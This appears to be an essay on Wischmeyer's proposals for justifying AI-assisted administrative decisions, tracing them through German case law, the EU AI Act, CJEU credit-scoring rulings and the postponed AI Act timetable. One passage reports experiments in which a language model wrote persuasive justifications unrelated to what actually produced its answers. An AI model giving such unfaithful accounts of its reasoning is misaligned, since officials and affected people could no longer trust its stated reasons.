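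The decision supports Wischmeyer's position without settling the question. Under the procedure it considered, a device is approved in general, but specific doubts can still be raised in individual cases. The chamber justified this simpler procedure by the huge number of traffic cases and by the difference between a regulatory fine and criminal punishment, which is close to Wischmeyer's idea of grading the requirements by field. But the complaint was inadmissible, so the chamber did not rule on the merits, and the case did not involve AI. The chamber also read the Saarland judgment more narrowly than Wischmeyer had. On its reading, the Saarland court may require data to be stored only where a driver has no other reliable means of defence, and where storage is technically possible and would help to verify the measurement. A rule with those conditions would not necessarily keep public authorities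 from using neural networks.

In November 2023, North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court adopted the federal chamber's point about creating evidence. But in March 2025, when it dismissed a complaint about an €80 fine, the same court noted that courts and scholars were still divided over whether withholding measurement data can violate the right to be heard.

The Leivtec XV3 shows that general approval can miss errors. PTB approved the device in July 2009. In an interim report of October 2020, it mentioned a suspicion that the device gave impermissible readings for some newer vehicles in very special circumstances, but it had not managed to reproduce the problem. PTB acknowledges in its final report on the matter (2021) that outside experts then found such errors by comparing the device's readings for specially prepared vehicles with those of independent equipment. PTB confirmed the errors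 in its own test series of 31 March 2021. According to its second interim report (2021), the errors in that series all favoured the driver.

A competent institute had approved a device that measures a single quantity, and more than a decade passed before outsiders demonstrated the fault, though this does not prove that many drivers paid fines they did not owe. The driver in the federal case argued that experts with raw data could have noticed the fault earlier. If he was right, even system-level review depends on keeping records of individual cases, because people find the concrete signs of error that the courts ask for in those records.

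### Machines that argue law

Whether a traveller lied is a question of fact. Authorities also have to interpret statutes, which Wischmeyer discusses separately because debates about automation often confuse the two. He leaves aside whether a machine can be a rational subject, because the law requires only a defensible argument by recognised methods, whatever the moral status of its author. A learning system that reuses arguments from earlier decisions in a similar case reminds him of a poor caseworker who has not understood the law and copies passages from old files. This is not ideal, but it happens, and if the argument is basically sound, the decision has reasons.

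In 2020 Wischmeyer thought machines would soon reach their limits this way. Many statutes contain open terms, so an official applying them has to make further choices, including which circumstances of the case matter. He regards this openness as a central feature of democratic law and warns against removing it to suit computers. He was prepared to leave trivial cases to machines, mainly simple if-then decisions that authorities make in large numbers. He argues that § 35a is a poor guide to which cases are trivial, because some decisions without discretion require difficult weighing, while internal guidelines make some discretionary ones routine.

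Hard cases raise a problem that transparency cannot solve. Suppose an immigration office lets a system decide what counts as undue hardship, and omits a full legal argument because the system cannot write one. The office could publish all its data and test results, but the argument would still be missing. It would have left a contestable choice about what a statute means to the system or its designers. Wischmeyer calls this a problem of legitimacy. The law asks for fewer reasons from bodies that have other sources of legitimacy, and parliament need not give any for its statutes, but a software company has no such source. He thinks somebody might develop a "new structure of legitimacy" for such systems, but he does not attempt it himself.

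The legal debate about automated decisions is older than machine learning. Annette Guckelberger, in *E-Government*, traces it to the late 1950s. Karl Zeidler then divided such decisions into a legal part and a technical part. Hans Peter Bull and Luhmann replied that the whole decision belonged to the administration, because it had programmed the machine. Their argument is less convincing when a private company trains the model and no official has written its rules.

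Wischmeyer's description of the technology is out of date, because language models can now set out a contested legal question, argue for either reading of the statute and draft the decision. Herrmann and Breitinger (2026), however, report in *KI in der Rechtsprüfung* that language models can manage single steps, such as applying a definition to the facts, but do not consistently follow the whole sequence of checks that a legal examination requires. They cite research on models that scored above 90 per cent at predicting case outcomes yet could miss central legal steps, and on others that reacted to irrelevant details such as the name of the lower court. But most of their evidence against language models dates from 2024 or earlier, and their standard example is GPT-3 from 2020, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their objection to explainable AI is less dated. A technical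 account of why a model produced a text is not a legal justification, which has to show how the facts meet the legal tests.

Wischmeyer's restriction of AI to trivial cases therefore no longer reflects what machines can do, but his argument about legitimacy still holds and has become more urgent. In 2020 the technology was too weak to decide hard cases, whereas now only the law reserves them for officials. Fluent models also make sham justifications easier to produce. § 39 requires an authority to state the grounds that led to its decision, and on the prevailing view it can meet this duty even if those grounds turn out to be wrong. But the experiments with hidden hints showed that a model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what produced its answer. If an official signs such a text without thinking about the case, the stated reasons are not ones on which anyone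 based the decision.

If a ministry can predict how a model will behave in new cases, it arguably has more control over the model than over several hundred caseworkers. It can write the model's instructions, test them on old files and withdraw the system overnight. This control is perhaps a starting point for the structure that Wischmeyer leaves open.

### Reviewing a model that has no single task

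Wischmeyer trusts system-level review because developers could program the systems he knew for very specific tasks and measure their performance exactly. A general-purpose language model is not built for one specific task. An authority might use the same model to summarise files, translate letters and assess hardship, and good results in one job would not show that it does the others well. The authority therefore has to test each use separately, with the model version, instructions and documents that its staff will use, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

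System-level review is quite feasible for factual and routine work, where someone can check the answers. A benefits office can have the model extract incomes from 2,000 old applications and compare the results with the correct figures. Hardship decisions cannot be checked this way, because experienced officials disagree about them. A test would mostly measure how closely the model follows the office's past practice, including its prejudices. System-level review therefore helps least with the open legal questions on which Wischmeyer already considered transparency insufficient.

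### Police work

Wischmeyer's publication list includes several works on policing. In 2019 he published a chapter on predictive policing and the side effects of automating security law. He and Karl Mauer wrote the German contribution to a 2025 series on national facial recognition laws. He also wrote short notes for a legal training journal on the 2023 speed-camera decision and on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023 about automated data analysis by the police in Hesse and Hamburg. His handbook chapter on government and administration by AI appeared in 2020, and he announced an expanded edition for 2025.

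The February judgment allowed such analysis in principle, with certain restrictions, according to euro security's *Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann announces*. Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, responded that he would seek a basis in the state's police act for VeRA, a planned search and analysis system, but gave no date for its introduction. Wischmeyer's comparison with rules that treat cases by type also implies that the legislature should decide before the authority uses the system.

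His criteria make opaque systems harder to justify in police work than in tax offices, because police measures often affect fundamental rights directly. They also suggest differences between police tools. A forecast that sends more patrols to a district does not by itself decide anything about a particular person, though residents may feel the effects. A facial recognition match can lead straight to an arrest. But an officer can check the match by comparing the two faces herself, even if nobody can explain how the software made it, and she cannot check a burglary forecast in the same way. The comparison protects the suspect only if she makes it instead of simply accepting the software's match.

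## His proposals and European Union law since 2020

The EU had no AI law when Wischmeyer presented his new structure of reason-giving in Hamburg on 5 March 2020. The European Commission had published a White Paper on AI two weeks earlier. In a footnote to the printed version of his talk, Wischmeyer remarks that the White Paper broadly followed the Data Ethics Commission in grading rules by risk, a model familiar from technology law. He notes that lawmakers had yet to settle whether to write rules for each sector or for AI in general, how to assess the risk of a particular system, and how far to rely on self-regulation. He took only transparency rules for granted, because every plan contained them. He also quotes with approval the White Paper's remark that developers largely define and constrain what AI products do. This fits his view that people can control a system even if they cannot trace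 its individual outputs.

Much of Wischmeyer's later writing on EU digital law is about platforms and data. His publication list includes a 2023 article with Peter Meißner on whether EU fundamental rights bind private platforms under the Digital Services Act, and a commentary on part of the German statute that accompanies the Act. In January 2022 he gave a lecture in Düsseldorf titled "Government AI says no: but why?". Two 2025 texts deal directly with AI and its risks, one on sustainability and one on cybersecurity. The works he announced for 2026 are on other subjects.

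### Sustainability and cybersecurity

"Ökologische Nachhaltigkeit durch KI-Regulierung" ("Ecological Sustainability through AI Regulation") is a forty-page chapter in *Das Recht der digital-ökologischen Transformation*, edited by von Landenberg-Roberg and Pilniok (2025). It grew out of a colloquium in Berlin in November 2024. The editors note that politicians and researchers hope digital technology will speed up the move to a sustainable economy, but that the technology itself uses more and more energy and materials. They don't expect the technology to become greener, or its ecological potential to be fully used, without legal regulation.

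Wischmeyer discusses both using AI to help the environment and making AI itself less wasteful, which the volume's index calls "green by AI" and "green in AI". The index also lists, for his pages, the training of models, their greenhouse gas emissions, the semiconductor industry, "techno-solutionist utopias" and rebound effects, in which efficiency gains lead people to consume more. The legal entries include the AI Act's design requirements and legislative history, its voluntary codes of conduct, the German Energy Efficiency Act, the EU's taxonomy of sustainable investments, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision.

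The AI Act has few binding rules on the environment. Providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy a model is known or estimated to consume, and the Commission must request standards for reporting and reducing the resource use of AI systems. *KI-Regulierung im Zeichen der Nachhaltigkeit*, an article in a German journal on ecological economics, notes that the Act only encourages providers without such duties to follow these standards, and concludes that ecological sustainability has not been central to AI regulation so far. The Act grades systems by the harm their use may do to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system's electricity consumption does not move it into a higher risk class.

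Cybersecurity is closer to Wischmeyer's main field. He wrote his second book-length thesis on information security (2023) and gave two talks on AI and cybersecurity in 2021. His chapter "Generative AI and Cybersecurity" appeared online in a handbook in 2025. In *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, Hacker, Engel and colleagues (2026) list cybersecurity, misinformation, unsustainability and discrimination among the main concerns about generative AI. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand manipulation, such as false examples planted in the training data or inputs crafted to mislead the model. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models.

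An individual right to explanation would do little about a model's energy use or security. Someone who learns why a bank refused her a loan does not learn how much electricity the bank's model uses or whether an attacker has tampered with its training data, whereas an inspector can find out both.

### His instruments in the AI Act

The AI Act answers each of the questions he had called open. It applies across sectors, but a system's risk class depends mainly on its use. Schöbel (2025), in *Die KI-VO und Compliance-Anforderungen für die deutsche Hochschullandschaft*, lists the classes as prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with special transparency duties, and low-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate regime.

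Lawmakers addressed the problem of grading risk largely with lists. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. It also covers lie detectors and similar tools at the border, so a system like iBorderCtrl would count as high-risk. But under the preamble, systems that tax offices use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

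Most duties fall on providers, which develop systems or put them on the market, and deployers, such as banks or benefits offices, which use them. The table compares these duties with what Wischmeyer wanted.

| What Wischmeyer wanted | What the AI Act contains | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Notice for people who talk to a machine, and marking of synthetic content (Article 50); notice for people about whom a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions (Article 26(11)) | Well for high-risk uses, poorly for other decisions |
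| Records of what a system does | Automatic event logs, with a minimum storage period of six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Well, but the period is short |
| Detailed accounts for experts | Technical documentation on design, logic, data and tests, which the provider keeps for ten years (Articles 11 and 18) | Well |
| Information for the person concerned | An explanation of certain decisions on request (Article 86) | Partly |
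| Access for researchers and citizens | An EU register of most Annex III systems, with a non-public part for police, migration and border systems (Articles 49 and 71) | Weakly |
| Reports to authorities | Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Partly |
| Audits | Conformity assessment before sale, which most Annex III providers carry out themselves (Article 43) | Weakly |
| Expert supervisors | Market surveillance authorities with technical staff and access to data (Articles 70 and 74) | Well |
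| Trained courts | No rule | Not at all |

Wischmeyer objected that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out systems that only assist a human. The duty to notify people under Article 26(11) of the AI Act includes such systems, but deployers only have to tell people that the system is being used on them. Wischmeyer also wanted people to learn about the system's quality standards and the groups with which it compared them.

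The provider gives much of that information to the deployer instead. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must also help the deployer to interpret the output. An official who receives a warning from such a system can therefore learn how often it is wrong. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Wischmeyer doubted the value of a human signature because of this tendency, and an official with sixty files on her desk may still give in to it.

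The logs record events during a system's operation, which helps to reconstruct what happened, but they need not show why a neural network produced a particular result. The six-month minimum for keeping them is also short. Outsiders demonstrated the fault in the Leivtec XV3 speed-measuring device more than a decade after its approval, and logs that operators had deleted years earlier would not have helped them. Other laws can require longer storage.

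The AI Act comes closest to Wischmeyer's proposals in its rules on supervision. Each member state must give its authorities enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market, can examine the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. It can also obtain the source code if other tests have not been enough and it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Its staff must protect trade secrets. This combination of access and confidentiality is very nearly the arrangement he proposed for secrecy.

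The AI Act falls further short of Wischmeyer's proposals on outside audits. He wanted independent tests that affected people could sometimes initiate, but most providers of Annex III systems certify their own systems. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The Act does not entitle the complainant to a test of the system or a new decision in their own case.

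In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, gives courts a similar power and treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan.

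### Supervision in Germany

Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. On 12 September 2025, the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs presented the version of its draft implementing law that Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* cites. The draft gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways. The agency was to run a centre to coordinate the authorities and share expertise with them. The financial regulator BaFin was to supervise AI in regulated financial services.

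The ministry planned an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise systems in policing, migration, border control and justice. Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires the supervisor in these fields to be as independent as a data protection authority. An ordinary federal agency takes instructions from a ministry, which would be awkward if the agency had to inspect the federal police's software.

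This design largely suits Wischmeyer's argument. A single competence centre can employ specialists whom a small authority could not afford, and BaFin already knows how banks assess credit. A statute can create the posts, but the authority still has to fill them with people who can test a neural network. Because the draft concerned authorities, it also did nothing for the training of judges, which Wischmeyer considers just as necessary.

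### What the Court of Justice requires

EU law also moved towards the individual right that Wischmeyer had criticised. The Court of Justice took the first step in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor credit score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that the bank, rather than SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

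The Court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person concerned might never learn how her score was calculated, because the bank would not know and SCHUFA would not have to tell her. The ruling narrows the gap in the rules for systems that assist human decisions, which had concerned Wischmeyer, at least where the human mostly follows the system's output. SCHUFA had also been the defendant in the German credit-scoring judgment of 2014.

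*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation from the credit agency of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach that result.

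Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a layperson could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

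Wischmeyer's reading of Article 15 as a right to a general description of the system is therefore no longer the law. The ruling also limits the freedom he hoped to leave to national legislatures. He wrote in 2020 that the GDPR was flexible enough for his approach, because member states may authorise automated decisions if they provide suitable safeguards. Member states may still do so, but the authority must now also give the explanation, unless the legislature has validly restricted the right of access.

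On the policy question, the Court is closer to Wischmeyer. It accepts that code and formulas are useless to a layperson, and it gives the citizen and the reviewing body different levels of detail, as he proposed. Like him, it prefers to decide about secrets case by case rather than allow a blanket exception. The right covers information similar to what he would have given the affected person, namely the data basis, decision logic and inferences.

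His objection about accuracy remains partly unanswered, however. A company can probably give an intelligible and accurate explanation of a credit model with a few dozen weighted factors. But the Court did not say what the operator of a large neural network should do if no explanation can be both intelligible and accurate.

After the ruling, the bank could no longer send the woman with debts of €9,000 a vague description of its scoring. It could perhaps tell her instead that debts of €5,500 would have got her the loan. If the system used her address to apply a higher threshold, that was one of the principles it applied to her data. Leaving it out would probably breach Article 15, but she could not notice the omission herself.

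### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies if the deployer based a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

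Article 86 of the AI Act will mainly be used where a human decides with a machine's help. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions usually cover decisions made entirely by machine, as well as credit scores that a bank more or less adopts. If a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several, those rules may not apply, and Article 86 applies instead.

Wischmeyer could accept this right quite easily, because the deployer has to explain only its own decision and the system's part in it, which is less than a causal account of the output. German authorities must already state the grounds for their decisions under § 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and these grounds overlap with the main elements of the decision, so the right changes less for them than for private banks.

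Article 86 would not solve Wischmeyer's problem at the border. The traveller whom a guard turned away would learn that the software had reported a deception and that the guard had relied on the report, but not what had led the software to report it.

### The postponed timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. As *KI-Omnibus* (2026), a client note from the law firm SZA, explains, the amendment also separates the AI Act more clearly from the rules for particular products, relaxes the requirements on AI competence and reduces paperwork for some mid-sized companies. The EU wanted to simplify the Act without lowering the level of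 protection.

The delay affects many of the duties Wischmeyer would have welcomed, including those on documentation, logs, instructions for deployers and notice to the people concerned. Authorities can prepare for these duties but cannot yet enforce them. Most of the labelling duties in Article 50, however, have applied since August 2026.

The date from which Article 86 applies is harder to determine. The article is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before 2 December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but relying on that would be risky.

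A person refused credit by an automated system can already demand an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, but the market surveillance authority cannot hold the bank to the AI Act's high-risk rules until the end of 2027. Wischmeyer wanted strong supervisors to come first, with the individual's claim supporting them, and for now EU law has reversed that order.
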